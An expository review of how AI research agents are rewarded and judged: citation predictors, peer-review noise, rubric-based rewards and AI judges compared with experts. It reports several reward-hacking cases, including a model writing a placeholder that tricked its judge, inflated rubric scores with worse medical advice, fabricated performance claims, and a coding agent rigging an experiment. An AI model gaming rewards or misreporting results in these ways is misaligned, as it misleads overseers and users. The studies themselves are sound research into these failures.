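
Even so, the harder test is more relevant to training, because the ideas in a training group are all follow-ups to the same paper and so resemble closely matched pairs. They are also all written by an AI, and on pairs of AI ideas Scientific Judge did about as well as chance. The test included only 50 such pairs, so its true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 65%. But a generator trained on a judge like this may mostly learn to produce the kinds of ideas the judge tends to pick, whether or not they are better.

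The 20% is worse than guessing, so the judge usually picked the idea that two experts thought was worse. Many general reward models also did badly here, and Xin and colleagues think these models are biased toward AI-generated content. A bias toward machine-written prose can't fully explain the results, because a language model had also rewritten the human ideas as proposals.

### What IdeaReward learned

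IdeaReward had an advantage on this benchmark because Xin and colleagues trained it on the same kind of proposal, made from earlier papers. They also trained it on some pairs in which the human idea automatically counted as better, which probably helps explain the 98%. To test whether it was simply detecting who wrote each idea, they collected 60 pairs in which the AI idea was stronger, and its accuracy fell to 76.7%. So it has some bias toward human ideas, but authorship isn't all it detects.

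On the peer-review pairs, a crude rule of choosing the proposal that mentions more baselines (the existing methods that a new method has to beat) is right 57.0% of the time, nearly as often as GPT-5.5, at 58.0%. The same rule is right only 44% of the time on citation pairs, so its success does not carry over to citations. A lab that used reviews alone as its reward might get proposals with very long lists of baselines.

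Xin and colleagues also asked two AI researchers to rank some of the anonymous proposals. The researchers agreed with the citation counts in 84% of 50 pairs, while IdeaReward agreed in 72.4% of the full set. This suggests that the proposals contain information that IdeaReward misses, although the researchers may have recognized some of the well-known papers.

A lab could use such a model to choose among ideas without training the generator on its scores, which gives the generator less opportunity to exploit the model's mistakes. Xin and colleagues tried this on 60 topics, with seven AI-generated ideas for each. Experts preferred IdeaReward's choice on 19 topics and GPT-5.5's on 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the other 30, the two models chose the same idea or the experts found their choices comparable.

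### Already published ideas

A research idea can look excellent because it repeats earlier work. Xin and colleagues turned 50 papers published in 2025 into anonymous proposals and gave them to four AI evaluators, three of which could search for earlier work. Each evaluator rated between 42% and 100% of these published ideas as novel.

The failures had different causes. InnoEval searched the web but found the original paper for only 14% of the ideas. ARIS found it for 48% and made the fewest mistakes. Intern-Atlas, which searches a database of papers, found the original for 80% of the ideas and still rated every one of them as novel. Better search would help InnoEval, but Intern-Atlas mostly needs to make better use of what it finds.

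A generator can get a high score from a citation-based reward by restating a successful paper in new words. The judge would be right that researchers like the idea, but the lab would gain nothing. A lab can reduce this risk by penalizing similarity to existing work, but this may also penalize a method that applies an old idea to a new problem.

### Five levels of citations

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object that comparing papers in pairs discards information about how many citations each paper got. They also think Scientific Judge can succeed by recognizing popular topics. They took 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024 and used a language model to extract each paper's research goal and its idea for reaching it. They then sorted the papers into five classes by citations per year, from about 0.3 or fewer in the lowest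 class to 40 or more in the highest.

Their reward model predicts the class from the goal and the idea. It was right 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5, and within one class 90.6% of the time. But the goal alone may reveal much about how many citations to expect. When the model supplies rewards for training, all the ideas in a group have the same goal, so its 48.0% accuracy doesn't show how well it can tell those ideas apart.

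Kale and colleagues used this model to train an idea generator. Three language models then compared each new idea with the published one for the same goal and rated whether the new one was impactful. By majority vote, 30.66% of ideas were rated impactful before training, 26.61% after the generator had learned to imitate published ideas, and 51.66% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gave the best results with all three evaluators, but the share of its ideas rated impactful varied widely, with 81.8% for GPT-4.1 and 19.9% for GPT-5.1.

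One of the sample ideas is a way to stop people from fooling face recognition with photographs or masks. The description produced after reinforcement learning contains the claim of "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had built the system and Kale and colleagues had tried to keep results out of their training data. A single example doesn't show how often this happens, but a generator would learn to make such claims if they raised the predicted number of citations.

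### How often reviewers agree

A model can't predict reviewers' decisions much better than the reviewers can predict one another's. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice measured how often reviewers agree by sending a sample of submissions to two independent committees.

In 2014 the two committees agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). If they had accepted papers at random, they would have agreed on 23.5%. The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was much larger. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers, while random decisions would have led them to disagree on about 35%. At least thirteen papers rejected by one committee got a spotlight, a mark of distinction, from the other. Many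 of the disagreements were about borderline papers, and excluding the mildest disagreements lowers the rate to 16.0%.

These numbers give a rough idea of how good a reward model could be. In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had about a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, and a paper that one committee rejected had about a 15% chance. If we used the second committee to guess which of two papers the first had accepted and which it had rejected, it would accept only the paper the first committee accepted 42% of the time, accept only the other paper 8% of the time, and accept or reject both the remaining 50%. Counting ties as half, the second committee scores 67%, almost exactly IdeaReward's score on peer review.

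The comparison is a little unfair to the committee, because its detailed scores contain more information than its decisions. Xin and colleagues also left out the closest pairs. Still, 67.8% is more impressive than it looks, since the labels are so noisy.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* compares reviewers' quality scores for the 2014 papers with the papers' later citations. It finds no correlation among papers the conference accepted, but it does find one among rejected papers that were later published elsewhere. Reviewers seem to be better at recognizing weak papers than at picking out the best of the good ones. A lab that rewards its models for good reviews should therefore expect fewer bad papers, but not necessarily more great ones.

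### Papers that wait for recognition

Random disagreement among reviewers tends to cancel out over thousands of training pairs, but a bias that most researchers share does not. There is some evidence that early citations are biased against novel work.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, studied research articles published in 2001. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of distant journals. In the long run, highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the 1% most cited, but they had no advantage in the first few years. Their citation counts also varied more, and the extra citations came mostly from other fields. Journals with high impact factors were less likely to publish highly novel papers.

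This is an imperfect test, because a paper can have an unusual reference list without having a new idea. But the result is what one would expect if later uses are hard to foresee. Researchers in other fields need time to discover a paper and work out how to use it.

In extreme cases the wait lasts for decades. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) looked for such papers among 22 million in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and measure how far the paper stays below the line in between:

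delay = sum over the years of (line − actual citations) / max(1, actual citations)

If a paper has no citations until the tenth year after publication, when it gets 20, the line rises by two a year and the delay is 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. A paper whose citations rise steadily by two a year has a delay of zero. A famous example of delayed recognition is the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on a puzzling prediction of quantum mechanics. Its citations rose sharply only in the 1990s. Ke and colleagues found no sharp boundary between such papers and ordinary ones, so delayed recognition is a matter of degree.

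Tong and colleagues' definition of impact counts a citation in year 50 as much as one in year 1, but their data are biased against late citations because some of the papers were only a year old when the citations were counted. Xin and colleagues' data have the same bias, since their test papers were all less than two years old. Averaging over the years, as Kale and colleagues do, also hides a late success. A paper with no citations for ten years and 40 a year for the next four averages about 11 a year, which puts it in their middle class instead of the top one.

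Tong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest modeling how citations change over time. A lab could also train its judge only on papers at least fifteen years old. The judge would then learn what researchers came to value in work from before 2012, which may be a reasonable guide in number theory but is a poor one in machine learning.

### Hume's critics

Tong and colleagues appeal to the philosopher David Hume to defend their use of citations. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume asked how one opinion about art can be better than another if beauty depends on feeling. He answered that the standard is the joint verdict of good critics, who have sound judgment, notice fine details, are practiced and unprejudiced, and have compared many works. Tong and colleagues think that a research community reaches a similar verdict through years of interaction, and that citations express it.

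But citations come from everybody who writes papers, whether or not they have these qualities. People cite the dataset they used, the method they claim to beat and the paper a reviewer told them to add. They can also see what others have cited, so early citations can lead to more. The Italian professors cited themselves more once it helped their careers. A citation count from the year after publication is much weaker evidence than Hume's own example of a sound verdict, which was that readers still admired Homer after two thousand years.

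A further problem is that someone might predict citations without judging the research, even if every citation came from an ideal critic. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste wine from a barrel. One thinks it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other notices a hint of iron. People laugh at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap at the bottom. The men's opinions deserved respect because they could taste what was in the wine. A merchant might predict such men's opinions quite accurately from the label and the price, without tasting anything.

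Scientific Judge sometimes predicts citations from a paper's brand or breadth of appeal. In one pair from July 2025, it chose Google's report on Gemini 2.5 over a system for extracting information from scientific documents, and its reasons included "brand power". In another, it chose a report on a new language model over a mathematically verified method that its assessment described as "rigorous and valuable" but too specialized. Both predictions were correct. Using them as a reward would have trained a model to favor famous brands and broad topics.

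In other cases it used the content. For example, it chose a software library for three-dimensional data over a method for a single task because many more people could use the library. IdeaReward also does much better than chance on pairs with no brand names, no results and nearly identical topics, so something in the ideas themselves must help predict their reception. Bermejo Barrera's claim that assessors see only outward signs is therefore too strong for these models.

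Whether reception is a good guide to value depends on the kind of work. Researchers who cite a software library have usually used it, and a library is good mostly because it is useful to many people. Citations of a theory are less informative, because a theory can be popular for years and still be false. Hume could treat the verdict of good critics as the standard of beauty because he thought beauty depended on human feeling, but whether a drug works does not depend on what researchers think of it.

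Repeating an experiment or testing a prediction sometimes shows whether a scientific finding was right. A lab could use such cases to test what its judge has learned, by pairing celebrated findings that later failed to replicate with neglected ones that turned out to be right, and showing the judge only what people knew at the time. A judge that had learned only to predict how findings are received would choose the celebrated ones.

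## Rubrics and expert judgement as rewards

A scientist can judge an experiment by reading its code and data, without guessing what other people will think of the paper. Labs would like to reward their models for passing this inspection, but they can't afford enough scientists to do it. Faraday, the agent that learned to reproduce missing figures, made roughly 50,000 attempts during training. Falck and colleagues paid experts £150 to rank up to six attempts, so ranking all 50,000 at that rate would have cost more than £1 million. Developers therefore write an expert's criteria down as a rubric and have a language model grade against it.

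### Exchange rates between criteria

A rubric usually becomes a reward through a weighted average. In the form that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes,

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where each s is 1 if the output meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the criterion's weight. Other rubrics, including Faraday's, allow scores between 0 and 1.

The weights are exchange rates. If they are all equal, a model that loses 0.1 for integrity can make up for it by gaining 0.1 for a better-looking figure. Suppose a judge grades two outputs on five criteria, and A beats B on everything except integrity:

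| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the other four criteria | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Integrity | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Lowest score | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.67 | 0.70 |

A scores higher under the average, and B under a rule that takes the lowest score. B would also have the higher average if integrity had more than 2/7 of the total weight, or 1.6 times the weight of each other criterion. The added weight increases the penalty for dishonesty but doesn't forbid it. At 2/7, an output with full marks on the other four criteria and 0.2 for integrity would still get 0.77.

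Taking the lowest score prevents the trade, but it ignores the other scores. An output with 0.7 for integrity and full marks elsewhere would get 0.7, the same as B, so better experiments would earn the model no extra reward until its integrity score rose. The geometric mean (the fifth root of the product of the five scores) is a compromise that gives B a slightly higher score.

A rubric can also weight qualities in ways that nobody chose. If ten equally weighted criteria are about thoroughness and two are about accuracy, thoroughness counts five times as much. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that training favors the qualities that many criteria cover, and that scores for some qualities fall while the total rises. They propose comparing outputs on each quality separately before combining the results.

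### Easy points

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a small model trained on medical questions with a weighted-sum rubric as its reward. Its score on this kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the particular patient. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury its advice about seeing a doctor.

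The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analyzing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it. A reminder to drink fluids can add as much to the reward as a correct decision about going to hospital, and is far easier to produce.

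To remedy this, they grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of its criteria. This recovered about a third of the loss without changing the wording of any criterion. A fuller version also cancels a group's credit for certain serious failures, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained with this version scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, well below the untrained model. On the original rubric, it scored higher than both the untrained model and the one trained on the sum. The group scores are still added together, so a model can still make up for losing credit in one group by gaining it in another.

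The damage varied by field. Two AI judges that compared answers without a rubric both preferred the untrained model in medicine and almost always preferred the trained one in creative and other writing. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 90% of pairs and the other in 1%, so the choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of rubric.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of such failures, one of which is grader error. They asked three stronger models to check each criterion that the training grader had newly marked as met. During training on science questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 63% to 75% with a weak grader but stayed between 19% and 28% with a better one. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

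The other cause is an incomplete rubric, which a better grader can't fix. Even with the stronger grader, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, concise and relevant. *RubricArmor* (2026) mentions a partial remedy, in which the trainer randomly drops some criteria at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. This doesn't add any criteria that the rubric lacks.

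A research model could pick up similar habits, such as mentioning a confounding factor without controlling for it. If a model can satisfy a criterion just by naming something, the criterion rewards the kind of outward sign Bermejo Barrera complained about.

### How Faraday's rubrics work

It is harder to get a high score from Faraday's judge with words alone, because the judge can inspect and rerun the code. The 310 tasks come from 100 papers, and each task has its own rubric. One task is to reproduce ten small plots from a statistics paper from 2000, each of which should show a similar U-shaped curve. On the criterion about the paper's claim, the rubric gives 0 if the curves are flat or wildly different and the agent doesn't admit the discrepancy, 0.5 if the U shape is clear in some plots but not in others, and 1 if all ten curves are clear and similar. An agent can also get 1 if some asymmetry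 remains and it acknowledges this.

Examples like these turn a judgment into a number. They also set the size of the gaps between scores, which GRPO depends on. A half-convincing set of plots is worth exactly half as much as a convincing one because the rubric assigns it 0.5.

The model that writes the rubric doesn't see the original figure, so that the rubric focuses on the paper's claim instead of details like the range of the axes. Faraday doesn't see the rubric. This makes it harder for Faraday to tailor its output to the criteria, but a model can still learn from its rewards what the judge scores highly.

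Inspecting the code matters because a good-looking figure can come from a rigged experiment. In one task, a small neural network was supposed to learn to produce a regular rhythm but at first failed to. When the coding model that Faraday directs tried to set up the network by hand, Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. OpenAI's Codex, working without Faraday, steered its network toward the right behavior and then selected a favorable checkpoint. Falck and colleagues picked this example from the tasks where the judge found the largest difference, so it isn't typical, but it shows a judge responding to the content of the work.

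The evidence that experts agree with the judge is fairly weak. Of the 117 expert rankings, 76 were for ten tasks that Falck and colleagues chose because the rubric judge disagreed most on them with a simpler judge that used the same general instructions for every task. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

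| Who ranked the attempts | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler judge and an expert | 0.15 | 57.5% |
| Rubric judge and an expert | 0.19 | 59.5% |
| Two experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge, twice | 0.66 | 83% |

When the two judges disagreed about a pair, experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could easily be chance (p = 0.109). Agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks, since the tasks tested here were the most disputed. The rubric judge's clearest advantage is consistency, with three of its gradings about as reliable as eight from the simpler judge. This makes the reward for GRPO less noisy, but the reward can still be wrong, and training can exploit a consistent mistake more easily than a random one.

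The other 41 rankings used attempts where the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 higher than both Claude and Codex. Experts ranked Faraday first in 71% of them, compared with a third by chance. So experts tend to agree with the judge when the score difference is large. But Faraday's overall win rates also include many small differences, and no human has checked whether Faraday is better on average.

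Falck and colleagues doubt that anyone can define a reward for research in general, so they chose replication, where people can more easily agree on what counts as good work. They also invented tasks by changing the dataset or the claim in an existing one. Faraday beat Codex on 19 of 20 invented tasks, according to a judge that nobody had tested on such tasks.

### Rubrics for research plans

A research plan has no original figure to compare it with, so Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, took their standards from published papers. A language model read each paper, wrote down the problem its authors had faced, and listed ten things a good plan for solving it would need. A 30-billion-parameter model then learned to write plans, while an unchanging copy of the original model graded them. Only the grader sees the list, so it can usefully grade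 plans that it couldn't have written.

An item counts only if the relevant part of the plan also follows seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting money. The reward is

reward = items satisfied / total items − penalty

where the penalty is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or ignores the required format, and 0 otherwise. Goel and colleagues added the word limit because early versions of the model wrote longer and longer plans.

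They then asked 25 machine learning experts to compare plans for 100 goals, which took 225 hours. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and rated them 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the other plans. The 2026 conference abstract of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* also reports that experts preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6% of goals.

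But the plans didn't improve in every way. Experts preferred the trained model for meeting the requirements (77%) and for soundness (73%), but not for clarity (44%) or feasibility (36%). The grader's scores don't seem to have reflected this. Its scores for efficiency rose, while those from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, fell. After about 120 training steps, the grader's overall scores kept rising but Claude's no longer did, so Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. As they point out, a lab training the world's strongest model has no stronger model to check the grader against, and would need human experts.

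A rubric taken from a paper may also penalize a plan for differing from the paper's approach. In one example, the task is to improve the instructions that language models use to operate software tools. The rubric requires a trial-and-error method and a rule for stopping once successive versions change little. A plan that solved the problem without trial and error would lose points, even if it were better than the paper's solution.

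General criteria avoid this problem. *COGTRL* (Kumbhar, Mashetty and colleagues, 2026) used a model to score proposed methods from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including novelty and potential impact, and experts preferred the trained models' methods to the alternatives 71% of the time. In both studies, though, the experts only read the proposals, and nobody carried them out.

### Tricking the judge

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas by giving it the questions behind published papers that were too recent for it to have read. The model got a reward of 1 if its idea matched the paper's method and 0 if it didn't, and no judge rated how good the idea was. They chose this reward because language models are better at recognizing similarity than novelty.

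Even this simple reward was easy to hack. They tried more than fifty versions of the judge's instructions, and during training the model learned to write ideas that were very long, vague, or full of irrelevant detail. In the strangest hack, the model wrote a placeholder like "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. Because the judge could see the paper's abstract, it filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that it matched the abstract, and awarded the point.

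To compare judges, seven experts labeled 177 ideas as matching or not. The original judge had a precision of 0.85, meaning 15% of the ideas it rewarded didn't match. Precision rose to 0.906 when one model analyzed the match before another decided, and to 1.00 in the final version, where two models debate the match and a third decides.

This doesn't show that the final judge can't be fooled. Salimi and colleagues used the same 177 ideas to choose among the judges, so some of the improvement may be luck. Even if the judge had rewarded all 177 and been right every time, its true error rate could be as high as 1.7%, and a model in training has thousands of chances to find such an error. The ideas came from earlier training runs, so they don't include tricks that a model might invent against the new judge.

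Precision also leaves out good ideas that a judge rejects. An idea better than the published one gets 0 if its method is different, so the reward is for rediscovery. But experts rated the trained model's ideas highly for novelty in tests that included 30 unsolved questions, which suggests that it learned something more general.

### Measuring novelty

A lab that wants new ideas may prefer to reward novelty directly. But a paper is novel only in relation to earlier work, so a judge can't assess its novelty from the paper alone. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, test automatic measures by changing the earlier work and leaving the paper as it is. They think any sensible measure should satisfy three axioms:

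- The paper's novelty score falls if the earlier work covers more of what it contains.
- The score rises if the earlier work becomes less relevant to it.
- The score falls if the comparison uses more recent work.

None of the ten systems Liu and Zhai tested did well on everything. Two that compare texts by their numerical representations almost always lowered a paper's score when the researchers added a copy or paraphrase of it to the earlier work. But when the researchers paraphrased a quarter of the paper's claims and scattered them among different earlier papers, these systems lowered the score only 66% and 53% of the time. A reward based on such a measure would stop a model from copying one paper but might not stop it from combining ideas taken from several.

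Human novelty ratings aren't a reliable standard either. Liu and Zhai took 200 conference papers whose reviewers agreed that they were especially novel or especially unoriginal. One system, RAG-Novelty, matched these ratings well, with a correlation of 0.69. It is supposed to compare a paper with related work, but when Liu and Zhai gave it the related work for a different, randomly chosen paper, the correlation was still 0.68. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation almost disappeared. The system was apparently responding to the papers' overall quality, and the reviewers had called good papers novel. It also failed to detect exact copies, much as the AI evaluators studied by Xin and colleagues rated published ideas as new.

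### Thousands of scientists and the AI judges

The largest comparison of AI judges with experts is a survey by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They had 26 language models propose hypotheses about the problems in 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and invited each preprint's authors to rate five hypotheses about their own paper. After removing careless answers, they had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. In each set, a scientist rated one hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and how willing they would be to pursue it.

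These ratings show how much weight the scientists gave to probability and novelty. Each extra point for probability was associated with 0.31 points more willingness to pursue a hypothesis, compared with 0.12 for each extra point for novelty. A lab could use these numbers as weights in a rubric, but its model would learn to propose fairly safe ideas. Biologists and medical researchers cared more about probability than social scientists did, so the weights also differ by field.

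The AI judges rated almost everything fairly high, while scientists gave weak ideas low ratings. Bao and colleagues also used the ratings to compare hypotheses in pairs, checking how often each AI judge gave the higher score to the one the scientist preferred.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Best existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
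| Trained on scientists' ratings, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on scientists' ratings, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |

The general judges scored low partly because they gave both hypotheses nearly the same rating. When they compared the two directly, they scored 53% to 61%, but their answers changed when Bao and colleagues rephrased the question. Two of the judges also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. A lab that uses such a judge as a reward could train its model to sound more like an AI.

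Bao and colleagues use agreement between independent conference reviewers, 61.0% of pairs, as a human baseline. The comparison is loose because the reviewers weren't the authors and were judging whole papers, not these hypotheses. The survey also tested fairly old AI judges. In *InsightPro* (2026), the newer GPT-6 Astra rated 72 research ideas, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with those of three experts, compared with 0.57 among the experts themselves. The exception was soundness, on which the experts agreed least with one another and Astra agreed with them even less.

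Agreeing with an expert as often as another expert does is a weak test of an AI judge. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed 58% of the time, and an AI judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. Suppose each expert independently picks the better report 70% of the time. Two experts would then agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, and a perfect judge would agree with an expert in 70%. The AI judge's 68% could therefore mean that it is nearly perfect or that it shares the experts' biases. With only ten pairs of reports, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

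AI judges are better at comparing whole systems than individual outputs, because many of their mistakes cancel out. *Before the Action* (2026) ranked language models by the quality of their hypotheses, using 1,500 pairwise comparisons, and the AI judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the experts'. Rubric scores distinguished the models less well, with most within one point of each other. But a reward in GRPO has to compare individual outputs, and the experts themselves often disagree on those comparisons.

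### Judgment that experts can't write down

Michael Polanyi argued that we know more than we can tell. People can recognize a friend's face among thousands, for example, but can't explain how they do it well enough for a stranger to find the friend. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and thought that science depends on it. An experienced biologist may feel that a result is too clean long before she can say what is wrong with it. If Polanyi is right, a rubric she writes will leave out some of her judgment, however carefully she writes it.

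The medical experiments fit this idea. Judges without a rubric noticed that answers had become worse in ways the rubric didn't mention. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, giving one overall score for the whole list of criteria recovered nearly 40% of the loss, slightly more than grouping them did. But a missing criterion may not be tacit, because the rubric's author may just not have thought of it. The physicians, for example, were able to write down "don't bury the important advice".

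Even if some judgment is tacit, a model may be able to learn it from examples. Polanyi thought that apprentices pick up a master's skill, including rules the master isn't aware of following, by watching and imitating. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey gave only ratings, without reasons, and a model trained on those ratings could predict the scientists' preferences much better than chance. Bao and colleagues conclude that the differences in taste between fields are "not ineffable". Falck and colleagues told their experts to rely on their own judgment, to capture tacit knowledge, but used the experts' rankings only to test the judge.

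This reply works for the part of an expert's judgment that shows up in her rankings of texts. Bao and colleagues note that scientists also know about failed experiments and methods that don't work, and that they write little of this down. A model could learn from a biologist's rankings which hypotheses she distrusts, but if her distrust comes from ten years with an unreliable instrument, the model may miss the next hypothesis she would distrust for that reason. A learned reward is also harder to inspect than a rubric. A lab can read a rubric and notice that integrity has too little weight, but it may miss the same flaw in a reward model.

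Expert judgment also changes. Most American geologists in 1950 rejected the idea that continents move, so a reward model trained on their rankings would have learned to give it low scores. They changed their minds in the 1960s, largely because of new evidence from the sea floor. A lab could have collected new rankings then, but the old reward would have discouraged its research model from looking for that evidence.
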